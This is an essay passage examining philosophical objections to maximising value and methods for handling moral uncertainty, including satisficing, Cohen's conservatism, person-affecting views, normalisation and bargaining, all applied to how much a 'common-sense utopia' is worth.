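Linear and bounded views differ on how much common-sense utopia is worth, but under both it is measured against the most value anyone could have had. Many philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat good things. Someone who loves a friend doesn't usually ask what fraction of the best possible relationship the friend provides. Some of these philosophers accept that futures can be ranked but deny that anyone has to aim for the best one. Others deny that a single ranking covers all good things.

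### Refusing the pill

The most familiar objection to hedonium still compares other goods with a maximum. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would never take one. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but still refused.

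Stock's answer applies premise 1 to one person's choice of how to spend an afternoon, since the pill yields more joy per hour than the laboratory does. Yudkowsky replies that a discovery has value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room with nobody watching. He also wouldn't enter a simulated world of imitation people, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. And he cares whether people reached their situation through their own efforts, so two futures with identical experiences can differ in value if somebody secretly arranged one of them.

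None of this counts against maximising. Yudkowsky is writing about where to steer the future, and he says that turning himself into a pleasure centre in a vat would waste humanity's potential, which implies that some other use of it is better. A civilisation with his values could still search for the arrangement that produces the most real and enjoyed discovery per unit of resources. On a linear view, a pleasant town with one good laboratory would be worth almost nothing by comparison. He and Stock disagree about what the best future contains, but either could accept the whole argument for "near zero" and apply it to his own idea of the best future.

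### Good enough

Michael Slote, in *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985), defended satisficing consequentialism, which still ranks outcomes from better to worse but counts an act as right if its results are good enough, even if the agent could have done better. He took the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In one of Slote's examples, a hotel manager finds a family stranded at night and gives them the first decent cabin he comes to, without checking the whole list for the best one. Slote thinks the manager has acted well.

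The theory is much less demanding than maximising. The usual complaint about maximising, as the philosopher McElwee describes it, is that people may do only what can be expected to bring about the most good, and must often give up treasured projects and even relationships to do it.

Whether common-sense utopia passes depends on how the theory sets the threshold. If "good enough" means half of what was attainable, then on a linear view the utopia fails by a factor of billions. If it means that everyone is free and very happy, the utopia passes however large the reachable universe is. Slote's hotel manager example supports the second reading, because the family's cabin doesn't get worse when the hotel builds a better one next door.

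The main objection to satisficing is that it lets people choose a worse outcome for no reason. Suppose that saving a hundred people is good enough, and that someone can save either a hundred or a thousand by pressing one of two equally convenient buttons. The theory permits saving only the hundred. Ben Bradley, in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), argues that versions of the theory even permit agents to go out of their way to prevent good outcomes, as long as enough good remains. A defender can limit the permission to cases where doing better would require a sacrifice from the agent. The agent would then have to save the thousand, but a civilisation that could fill another galaxy with happy people without sacrifice from anyone would also have to do so. Either way, the theory is about which acts are right, so it doesn't change the score of 0.0001.

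A reader made a more practical objection in the April 2026 forum discussion of the *Better Futures* essays. The essays compare humanity's task to sailing to an island. The reader, who leans towards hedonistic utilitarianism and accepts that near-best futures are rare, preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt that the ship will reach the island, so he argued that it would be better to improve the ship until it moves reliably towards better waters, even if it ends up at a "local optimum" (a state better than any similar one, but not the best overall). He cited Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which describes situations where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

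Moorhouse granted part of this. He wrote that people can ask how well things are going on board before the ship arrives or after it misses its destination, and that the value of the voyage may depend on the route. He also found it fairly plausible that the strategy most likely to produce a great future would have a lower expected value than other strategies. That strategy might, for example, mean centralising power and hoping that whoever held it chose well. He defended the pursuit of great futures only as a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value.

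As with the gambles described earlier, a guaranteed modest future is better than a small enough chance of the best one. The reader could well be right about what to do, since nobody knows how likely we are to reach the best future if we try, and a failed attempt might end much worse than steady improvement. But he takes the scores for granted, and a society that followed his advice perfectly could still end up with a tiny fraction of the attainable value.

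### Promoting and honouring

Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a good from honouring it. The blog post *Consequentialism by Philip Pettit* (2009) summarises an example from his essay in *A Companion to Ethics*, which supposes that the study of history is the ultimate good. Someone who promotes this good does whatever leads to the most study of history, which might mean raising money for other people's research, while someone who honours it becomes a historian.

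The two responses usually lead to similar actions, but they can conflict. *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit, 2000) uses pacifism as an example. The Quakers held that people should be non-violent themselves, even if the result was more violence overall, while Bertrand Russell wanted less violence in the world. Both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second because fighting it might have prevented more violence than it caused.

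A person who honours friendship is loyal to the friends she has. She wouldn't betray one of them to bring about a thousand friendships elsewhere, or trade them for a galaxy of bliss. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who betrays a friend to make several new ones hasn't shown how much he values friendship. Olson's *Buck-Passing and the Consequentialism/Deontology Distinction* describes Scanlon's view that to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to treat the valuable thing in certain ways. Those can be reasons to admire it, protect it or be loyal to it, as well as reasons to produce more of it.

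Elizabeth Anderson goes further in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), arguing that people value other people, animals and things directly, and that states of affairs mostly matter only because of who and what is in them. If she is right, the fact that a future contains more value isn't a basic reason to want it. We would first have to say who or what in that future deserves care, and what caring about them involves.

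Pettit's main argument for promoting is that it is simpler. People who honour friendship usually still want to promote prosperity, so they need two kinds of response and some account of which goods call for which. He also thinks honouring has an awkward consequence. Suppose a pacifist judges that it is right for anyone to renounce violence. She then has a reason to prefer that everybody does so. Sometimes, though, she would get the most people to renounce violence by using some herself. If she says she must still refrain, then "right" has to mean something like "right relative to me", and the rightness of her restraint gives nobody else a reason to want it. Pettit considers this a serious drawback but doesn't claim it is enough to rule honouring out.

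Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited* presents consequentialism as a generalisation of utilitarianism that allows for many goods besides happiness. A consequentialist of this kind does not have to calculate before every choice, because constant calculation might do less good than ordinary habits of loyalty and honesty. So promoting friendship may require people to be the kind of friend that Scanlon describes.

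Honouring friendship explains why it can be right to refuse to trade a friend for something more valuable. It offers much less guidance on an empty galaxy, where there is nobody to be loyal to yet. A civilisation that only honours friendship could leave the galaxy empty. If it decides to fill the galaxy, it needs some way to choose between a population of friends and a population of blissful hermits, and "be a good friend" doesn't provide one.

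### Keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He rejects the idea that a valuable thing matters only for the value it contains. He observes that people can decide to value a painting until something better comes along, but they can't decide to *cherish* it on those terms. If people cared only about the amount of value, they would never have a reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing itself, only the failure to replace it.

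Cohen distinguishes particular value, which something has as the particular thing it is, from personal value, which comes from its relation to someone. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate both in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*. A bride may keep her wedding dress for its personal value, although she could have a more beautiful one. To illustrate particular value, they imagine that Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a unique material and could destroy it to carve an even better *Eve*. Cohen's view implies that Michelangelo should keep the *David*.

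But Pugh and colleagues also consider a variation in which enough material was left over for the *Eve*, and just after finishing it Michelangelo thinks of a still better sculpture that would require destroying the *Eve*. The case for replacing the new *Eve* seems much stronger than the case for replacing the *David*, although both exist and both are beautiful. They conclude that a shared history gives people stronger reasons to keep something than its mere existence does. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the bias on how people become attached to things that are part of their lives and are hurt by losing them.

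A consequentialist can accommodate some of these cases. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that historical significance can be a source of non-instrumental value. Destroying the *David* would then destroy some of that value, and a maximiser would count the loss. Sass adds that people may still have stronger reasons to preserve historic things than the amount of value in them would explain.

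Cohen's bias isn't absolute. Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, writes it as a formula. Let *x* be the value of an existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets. The replacement should go ahead when

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If *y* is a billion times *x*, it will go ahead unless the extra weight is also about a billion times *x*. Cohen doesn't say how large the weight is. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect an answer.

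A moderate bias also makes the result depend on whether improvements come in small steps or all at once. Suppose a conservative accepts a replacement only if it is at least 5% better. She refuses one that is 1% better, so if improvements only come in steps of that size, she never changes anything. Yet 2,083 such steps would multiply the value by a billion, and she would accept a billionfold improvement if it came all at once.

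Bader finds a similar problem with mistakes. Suppose a statue is worth 10 and gets an extra weight of 3 because it exists. The sculptor could replace it with one worth 12 or one worth 14. Only the statue worth 14 is better by more than 3, so he should make that one. But if he wrongly makes the one worth 12, it gets the extra weight of 3 too. Replacing it with the one worth 14 would then gain only 2, so he should keep it and leave the mistake uncorrected. Bader suspects that Cohen went wrong by treating the claims of existing things as extra value. He suggests that existing things have a status that people must respect, which would bring Cohen's view closer to honouring.

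Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues that the bias covers too much. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle forever. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a slightly better one is available, even though the first exists and is good for its own sake. The bias can also favour the wrong thing. If scholars found a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could replace it with the lost original, they should, even though the fake is the one that exists. Nebel also discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that reasons to preserve depend on what people actually value. Valuing something in this sense requires being acquainted with it, and nobody can be acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet.

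Cohen calls conservatism an "expensive taste", because conservatives give up value to avoid giving up valuable things. But everything that people now cherish is in one star system out of about 10²² within reach, so a civilisation deciding what to do with the galaxies could preserve all of it and lose almost none of its resources. Conservatism is a strong objection to turning the Earth and its people into hedonium, but it gives little guidance about the other galaxies, where, as far as anyone knows, there may be little to conserve except natural wonders. Cohen would extend conservatism to things that will exist in future whatever we do, but this would not cover the inhabitants of those galaxies, who will exist only if someone decides to create them.

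### Who loses if the galaxies stay empty

Nebel himself proposes preserving things for which life can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. Some philosophers hold a related, person-affecting view, on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and so deny that an empty galaxy is a loss at all. Jan Narveson gave the best-known summary in 1973, writing that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Almost all of the gap in value between common-sense utopia and the best feasible future comes from the lives of beings who would never exist in the utopia. If nobody misses out, the utopia can score low without anyone being harmed or failed.

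Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is the standard objection. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child now and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, with a better start. Her child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, so her choice wasn't worse for that child, and it may not have been worse for anyone. Most people still think she had a reason to wait.

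The problem is far bigger for choices about the long-term future, because almost any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, two policies will have produced entirely different populations. Suppose one leads to common-sense utopia and the other to a dull, unequal society whose members find their lives barely worth living. Neither outcome is worse for anyone, so on a strict person-affecting view the utopia is no better. The view therefore removes most of the reason to bring the utopia about, along with the disappointment about how far it falls short of the maximum.

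Even the claim that adding happy people is neutral is hard to state consistently. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), considers adding one person at different levels of welfare. If adding her at level 5 and adding her at level 8 are each exactly as good as not adding her, then adding her at level 5 is exactly as good as adding her at level 8. But level 8 is better for her, so "neutral" can't mean "equally good". It might mean that the world with her is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without her. In that case, adding her can cancel out a harm to others, because a change that adds her and makes everyone else slightly worse off may no longer count as worse.

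A person-affecting view also still implies that some outcome is best. With about eight billion people alive, the reachable universe contains roughly two and a half galaxies per person. If someone's life could keep getting better or longer in proportion to the resources used, common-sense utopia would deprive existing people of almost everything they could have had. Most people would doubt that a human life could benefit from two whole galaxies of resources. If it can't, the person-affecting view works here partly because there is a limit to how much resources can improve or extend each life.

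### Goods without a common scale

Broome's extra person is an example of two outcomes where neither is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that many ordinary options are related in this way, and that a test can reveal it. Suppose that neither a life rich in friendship nor a life of bliss seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding one more pleasant afternoon to the life of bliss would make it the better life. Many people think it wouldn't, which would mean that the two lives weren't equal.

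Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it works, completeness fails. The scale of gambles would then fail too, because no probability of the best future would make the gamble exactly as good as a life of friendship. Without that scale, "a millionth of the maximum" would have no definite meaning.

The argument might show only that people don't know which life is better. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller still can't tell after a climber adds a stone to one of them, even though both mountains have exact heights. Broome has suggested instead that "better" is vague in such cases. Either explanation is hard to rule out by looking at cases, because people feel unsure in much the same way in all of them.

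The argument also concerns small improvements, while the disputed differences are enormous. Suppose the same resources could support either one lifelong friendship or a billion days of bliss. If the friendship is worth *w* days of bliss, it has *w* / 10⁹ of the value of the billion days. If the two goods have no exact exchange rate, several values of *w* are reasonable, and one option is better only if it is better at every reasonable value of *w*.

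| Reasonable values of *w* | Friendship's share of the value of the bliss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million | 0.000001 to 0.001 | The bliss is better |
| 1,000 to 1 trillion | 0.000001 to 1,000 | Neither is better |
| 1,000 upwards, without limit | 0.000001 upwards | Neither is better, however much bliss there is |

In the first row, the friendship has no exact score but is still worth next to nothing by comparison. The two goods remain incomparable at a billionfold difference only if the reasonable rates extend to at least a billion days of bliss for one friendship. Some people will accept this, and some will accept the last row, on which no amount of bliss is better than a friendship. Raz offers some support for refusing to trade. He thinks that being unwilling to exchange a friend for money is part of what friendship is, so anyone who would do it doesn't fully have a friend.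 This explains why a good friend refuses the exchange, but it leaves open how an onlooker should compare two universes.

Ruth Chang, in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), argues that incomparability is rarer than such cases suggest. She considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, a question that may seem impossible to answer. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary painter with almost no talent. Chang then imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one tiny step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, she says they are "on a par". Critics reply that her reasoning resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in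 which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Parity still violates the completeness condition, so a friendship that is on a par with some amount of bliss has no exact score. But Chang's example also shows that parity has limits, because Mozart isn't on a par with Talentlessi. If a universe of bliss is clearly better than one lukewarm acquaintance, then a large enough difference can decide between goods of different kinds, but we again have to ask how large.

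None of this makes common-sense utopia compare better with larger versions of itself. A universe with 10²² such utopias contains the same goods in the same proportions, so the ratio of one utopia's value to that universe's value is the same at every exchange rate between friendship and bliss. Unless value has a ceiling, that ratio is 1/10²².

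## Weighing rival value systems in one judgement

Few people who look at the arguments for and against a ceiling on value can be sure which side is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about what matters that would remain even if a person knew all the other facts. Someone with this doubt might give some weight to every view she finds credible when she makes choices. Common-sense utopia could then count for a lot in her decisions even if its value is near zero on one of those views.

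The most popular rule for such choices, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats doubt about ethics like doubt about facts. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each theory, weighted by the person's credence in that theory (the probability she gives it).

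A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, but the result depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 40% credence in a linear view and 20% in each of three bounded views would follow the linear view. If she counted the three bounded views as one theory, it would have 60% of her credence and she would follow it instead.

### An average of 0.53

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on how good or bad things can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good they can be.

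| Future | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The bounded views rate common-sense utopia highly because their ceiling is low enough for one star system to get most of the way there. The average of the three scores is

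(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533

By this reckoning, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. (The essay gives 54%, but its own arithmetic comes to 53.3%.) The utopia counts as mostly great, although on one of the three views it is worth only a ten-thousandth as much as the best feasible future.

Someone unsure which of the three views is true can use the average value of 0.53 to choose. But the utopia doesn't have that value on any of the views, and if the unbounded view is true, its terminal value is still 0.0001 of the maximum.

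### Stretching the scales

Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce this calculation to criticise it. The unit of each view's scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of the unbounded view's scores by 100 doesn't change how that view ranks gambles. But the multiplication makes the unbounded view count 100 times as much in an average with other views.

Setting the best feasible future at 1 on all three views therefore adds an assumption, namely that equally much is at stake between extinction and the best future whichever view is true. Suppose instead that *m* times as much is at stake if the unbounded view is true. The utopia's average score, as a share of the best future's average score, is then

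(0.0001*m* + 1.6) / (*m* + 2)

Common-sense utopia's share is 0.53 when *m* is 1, 0.13 when *m* is 10 and 0.016 when *m* is 100. When *m* is 8,000, all three views give common-sense utopia the same value and differ only on how much better the best future is. The utopia's share is then 0.0003. To bring it back up to a half, a person would have to be more than 99.99% sure that value has a ceiling.

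So the same credences in the same three views can make the utopia mostly great or nearly negligible, depending on the unit of value. The two-envelopes argument described earlier favours a familiar unit when we are uncertain about facts, and common-sense utopia is at least more familiar than the best feasible future. But it isn't obvious that a linear and a bounded utilitarian mean the same thing by one utopia's worth of value.

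Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare the problem to asking whether Alice prefers coffee to tea more strongly than Bob prefers beer to vodka, when all we know is how each of them ranks gambles. Their moral example is a policy that halves average welfare and quadruples the population. Total welfare doubles, so a total utilitarian thinks it wrong to reject the policy, while an average utilitarian thinks it wrong to adopt it. Neither theory provides a way to determine which wrong would be greater. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never possible, in which case neither the average of 0.53 nor the figure of 0.0003 has any meaning.

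### Rules for a common scale

Those who think theories can be compared need a rule for setting their scales, called a normalisation. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which makes the distance between the best and worst available actions equal for every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which instead equalises the typical spread of scores around the average. They argue that this is the best way to give theories an "equal say". They find two ways to make that idea precise, and argue that variance normalisation follows from natural assumptions under both, while range normalisation follows under only one.

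They also reject setting the scales afresh for each decision, as Lockhart's rule does, because a person who did that could choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C*, and *C* over *A* when offered two options at a time. They would instead set the scales once, across all the decisions a person might face. Their case for variance is tentative. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose writer worked with them on the search for a principled normalisation, reports that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

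Moorhouse and MacAskill have a separate objection to any rule that ties the scales to the best or worst feasible future. If we learned that the reachable universe is a billion times larger than we thought, in a discovery like the astronomers' in the 1920s, then under such a rule an unbounded view's score for any good of a fixed size would fall to a billionth of what it was.

Suppose the person with three views can fund one of two projects. The first adds 0.0001 on the unbounded view and nothing on the others. The second adds 0.00001 on each bounded view and nothing on the unbounded one. Averaged across the three views, the first is worth five times as much as the second. Then she learns that the universe is a billion times larger than she thought, and on the same average the second project is now worth 200 million times as much as the first. Neither project has anything to do with the newly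 discovered galaxies, and she has no new reason to doubt the unbounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this result absurd, and it seems a strong reason to reject 0.53.

A defender of equal say might fix the scales before anyone knows how large the universe is, but a footnote in MacAskill's collection describes where this could lead. On an unbounded view, influence matters most in possible worlds where far more value is available than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If every theory gets the same total influence, nearly all of the unbounded view's share would go to those worlds, leaving very little for this one. The bounded views would then determine what to do here, and common-sense utopia would score close to 0.8.

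Moorhouse and MacAskill also try comparing the views in pairs, without statistics. The unbounded view and the view that limits only the good seem to agree about bad things, since on both, twice the suffering is twice as bad. The two bounded views seem to agree about good things, since they set the same upper limit on value for the same reasons. Linking the pairs puts all three views on one scale. With the numbers in the table, the worst feasible future must score −10,000 on the unbounded view, so the best must score 10,000 and common-sense utopia 1. The utopia's average is then about 0.0003 of the best future's average, almost the same as when the three views agree on the utopia's value.

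That match is partly luck. If the worst feasible future scored −1,000,000 on the view that limits only the good, the same chain would make the utopia worth 100 on the unbounded view and still 0.8 on the bounded ones. Someone who compared those views directly, by asking how good a hundred billion happy people would be on each, might see no reason for such a gap.

### Safety or upside

The choice of method also affects what a person should do. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

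| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

They report that when the scales set the same distance from extinction to the best feasible future, the safety-focused option wins easily and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. Under variance normalisation, the safety-focused option is only slightly better. Under the pairwise method, the upside-focused option is much better.

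The next table shows scores calculated from the values given earlier, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Each score is a share of the best feasible future's average value, with extinction at 0. Variance normalisation also requires a probability for each kind of future. Its two rows use invented probabilities: 1 in 10,000 for the best future, a half for common-sense utopia, the stated figure for the worst future, and the remainder for extinction.

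| What the three views agree on | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Distance from worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Variance, worst future 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Variance, worst future 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.38 |
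| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the first row, a 10% chance of a future worth −10,000 on one view outweighs everything else. The pairwise method gives that loss just as much weight but puts the unbounded view's possible gains on the same enormous scale. The 70% chance of the best future then outweighs the 10% chance of the worst.

Variance normalisation can support either option. If very bad futures are rare among the possibilities used to set the scales, each lies many standard deviations from the average on the view that limits only the good, and that view then counts strongly against the upside-focused option. With these invented probabilities, the two options tie when the worst future has a chance of about 1 in 290,000. Nobody could defend a figure that precise, so giving each theory an "equal say" doesn't produce a stable verdict here.

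Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude, without much confidence, that unbounded views should have the most influence over choices between options that are all better than extinction. They infer that the fairest ways of handling uncertainty about which view is right are themselves fussy. The table supports this if "fussy" means that common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, since it scores at most 0.03 under the two methods they find most plausible. But 0.03 is a hundred times 0.0003, and deciding which is closer to the truth requires a comparison between theories that many philosophers think is impossible.

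### Delegates in one mind

Another approach uses no common scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, credit Nick Bostrom and others with the idea of an imaginary parliament whose delegates represent moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates debate, make deals and vote, and the person does what they decide. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord later developed the idea in more detail.

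If a simple majority decided everything, the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats would never need to compromise. Bostrom's solution was to have the delegates believe that a motion with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of passing, although the motion with the most votes always passes. Even delegates in a large majority then think they might lose, so they have a reason to make concessions.

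Suppose someone has 90% credence in linear hedonism and 10% in a view that prizes communities of friends, and is deciding what should happen to 20 billion galaxies. On each view, the other's preferred use of a galaxy has negligible value. If both views are linear with equal stakes, maximising expected choiceworthiness means turning every galaxy into hedonium, because a galaxy's expected value is 0.9 as hedonium and 0.1 as a home for communities of friends. In the parliament, the delegates believe that the hedonists have a 90% chance of winning everything and the friendship delegates have a 10% chance. Each side would settle for a guaranteed division that gives a tenth of the galaxies, 2 billion, to communities of friends.

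Now suppose the friendship view is bounded and gets halfway to its ceiling with one galaxy. A 10% chance of controlling everything gives it 10% of its ceiling on average, the same as a guaranteed ninth of a galaxy. Its delegates would therefore accept any guaranteed offer larger than that, while the hedonists would give up as many as 2 billion galaxies to avoid the risk of losing them all. Both sides want a deal, but the parliament model doesn't determine where in that range it should fall.

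### Bargaining by formula

In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the idea precise by dropping the voting and using a formula from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be an option's scores on two theories, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the person's credences in them. The "disagreement point" (*d*₁, *d*₂) gives what each theory would get if they failed to agree. Among the options that leave neither theory worse off than this, the person should choose the one with the highest value of

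(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies this product by the same factor for every option. So the theories need no common unit, and one theory can't dominate the decision just because the stakes are enormous under it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate that danger with a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, so under expected choiceworthiness she may have to devote her life to them anyway. The formula makes such results less likely but doesn't rule them out.

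If each theory would get its worst outcome when they fail to agree, the formula gives a linear friendship view 10% of the galaxies. It gives the bounded friendship view about 47,000 galaxies, enough to reach more than 99.99% of that view's ceiling. This reduces the hedonist's value by only about two millionths of the maximum. So things that are only partly good by the hedonist's standards can survive on a large scale, even though she has nine times the bargaining weight.

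Expected choiceworthiness can also protect the bounded view, because the first few galaxies add far more value on that view than later ones do. If both theories' scores run from 0 to 1, this method reserves almost exactly the same 47,000 galaxies. If the scores are instead set so that both theories agree on the value of the first small piece of the first galaxy, it reserves none. Bargaining does not require a choice between these scales.

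*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. The theories may then trade. In one example, a donor is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people at all. If each half of the money goes to the charity its theory favours, one half pays for extra births and the other prevents the same number, so the result has a value of 0 under both theories.

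Buying bed nets against malaria also has some value under both theories. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' illustrative numbers, each theory assigns 10 to spending everything on the charity it rates highest, −10 to spending everything on the one the other theory rates highest, and 3 to spending everything on bed nets. The formula puts all the money into bed nets, although both theories rate them at less than a third of the best option, because the two theories' scores for each of the other charities cancel out.

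### What happens if they can't agree

These results depend heavily on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no deal is reached. Two people who are bargaining usually know what that outcome would be. The theories in one person's head aren't really negotiating, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that there may be no fact about what would happen without a deal. They consider several possible disagreement points, including the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery that picks one theory to follow on everything, and doing nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose the outcome in which each theory's share is spent as that theory recommends.

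The table shows what the friendship view gets in the example with 20 billion galaxies and 10% credence.

| If the theories can't agree | Linear friendship view gets | Bounded friendship view gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each is left with its worst outcome | 2 billion galaxies | about 47,000 galaxies |
| A lottery weighted by credence picks one to decide everything | 2 billion galaxies | about 16,000 galaxies |
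| Each uses its own share | 2 billion galaxies | 2 billion galaxies |
| Every galaxy becomes hedonium | none | none |

The differences between the first three rows matter little on the bounded view, which reaches over 99.99% of its ceiling in each. In the last row, the hedonist already has everything she wants and gains nothing from a deal, so neither version of the friendship view gets anything. Bargaining reserves resources for partial goods only if the starting point already gives their defenders some power, and one could object that choosing such a starting point assumes they deserve that power.

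Even then, the formula doesn't always favour an actual division. When both theories are linear, a gamble with a 10% chance that all the galaxies go to communities of friends and a 90% chance that they all go to hedonium gives each theory the same expected score as dividing the galaxies 90 to 10, so the formula ranks the two plans equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide a charitable budget would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for all of it. A person who wants some friendship to exist for certain needs a further reason, such as a limit on how valuable friendship can be in total. On the bounded friendship view, which has such a limit, the gamble would achieve only 10% of the maximum value on average.

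### One decision or two

The answer can also depend on whether a person handles her choices separately or together. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, a woman must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian theory that gives far more weight to the donation and a common-sense theory that gives far more weight to the killing. If she handles the choices separately, the formula prescribes a coin toss for each. If she handles them together, it prescribes letting two die and spending the money on extinction risk, so each choice follows the theory that gives it more weight.

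The same can happen with partial goods. Suppose a person has equal credence in hedonism and in a view that mainly prizes the life and cultures that already exist. She must decide whether to turn the Earth into hedonium and whether to do the same to the distant galaxies. Under hedonism, converting the galaxies is worth 9 points and converting the Earth is worth 1. Under the other view, preserving the Earth is worth 9 points and leaving the galaxies as they are is worth 1.

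| How she decides | Hedonist's score | Other view's score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth and galaxies separately, each divided evenly | 5 | 5 |
| Both together: keep Earth, fill the galaxies with hedonium | 9 | 9 |

Here, making the decisions separately turns half the Earth into hedonium to satisfy a theory on which that matters very little. Treating them as one decision is obviously better, but people can't plan their whole lives as a single choice, and no smaller grouping of decisions is clearly right. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this problem the main challenge for bargaining approaches. Expected choiceworthiness avoids it whenever all the theories treat the issues as independent, because the best choice on each issue is then also part of the best overall plan.

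Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. They think the most plausible argument for bargaining is that it better resists theories that claim enormous stakes. Anyone who rejects bargaining must again choose a common scale, and on the scales in the earlier table, common-sense utopia's share of the best future's average value ranges from 0.0003 to 0.53.

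## Dividing resources, trading and making shared goods

A hedonist might reserve some galaxies for communities of friends because she isn't sure that hedonism is right. Even if she were certain, she might do so because other people want those galaxies and could interfere with her plans. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that bargains between groups with different values are the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future, if such futures are as rare as they think.

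### Sixty for certain

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so a fight has an expected value of 50 for each.

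But the ecologists care more about majestic animals and a variety of species than about vast numbers of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists would rate this at about 60 out of 100. The welfarists would also get 60, so both sides would prefer this deal to an even chance of 100 or nothing.

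This works because the welfarists can give the ecologists what they care about most while giving up little themselves. If every point one side gained took a point from the other, they couldn't both get more than 50. Tomasik illustrates the more favourable case with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − *w*²/100 when the welfarists get *w*. On that curve, the Nash formula from the previous section gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63.

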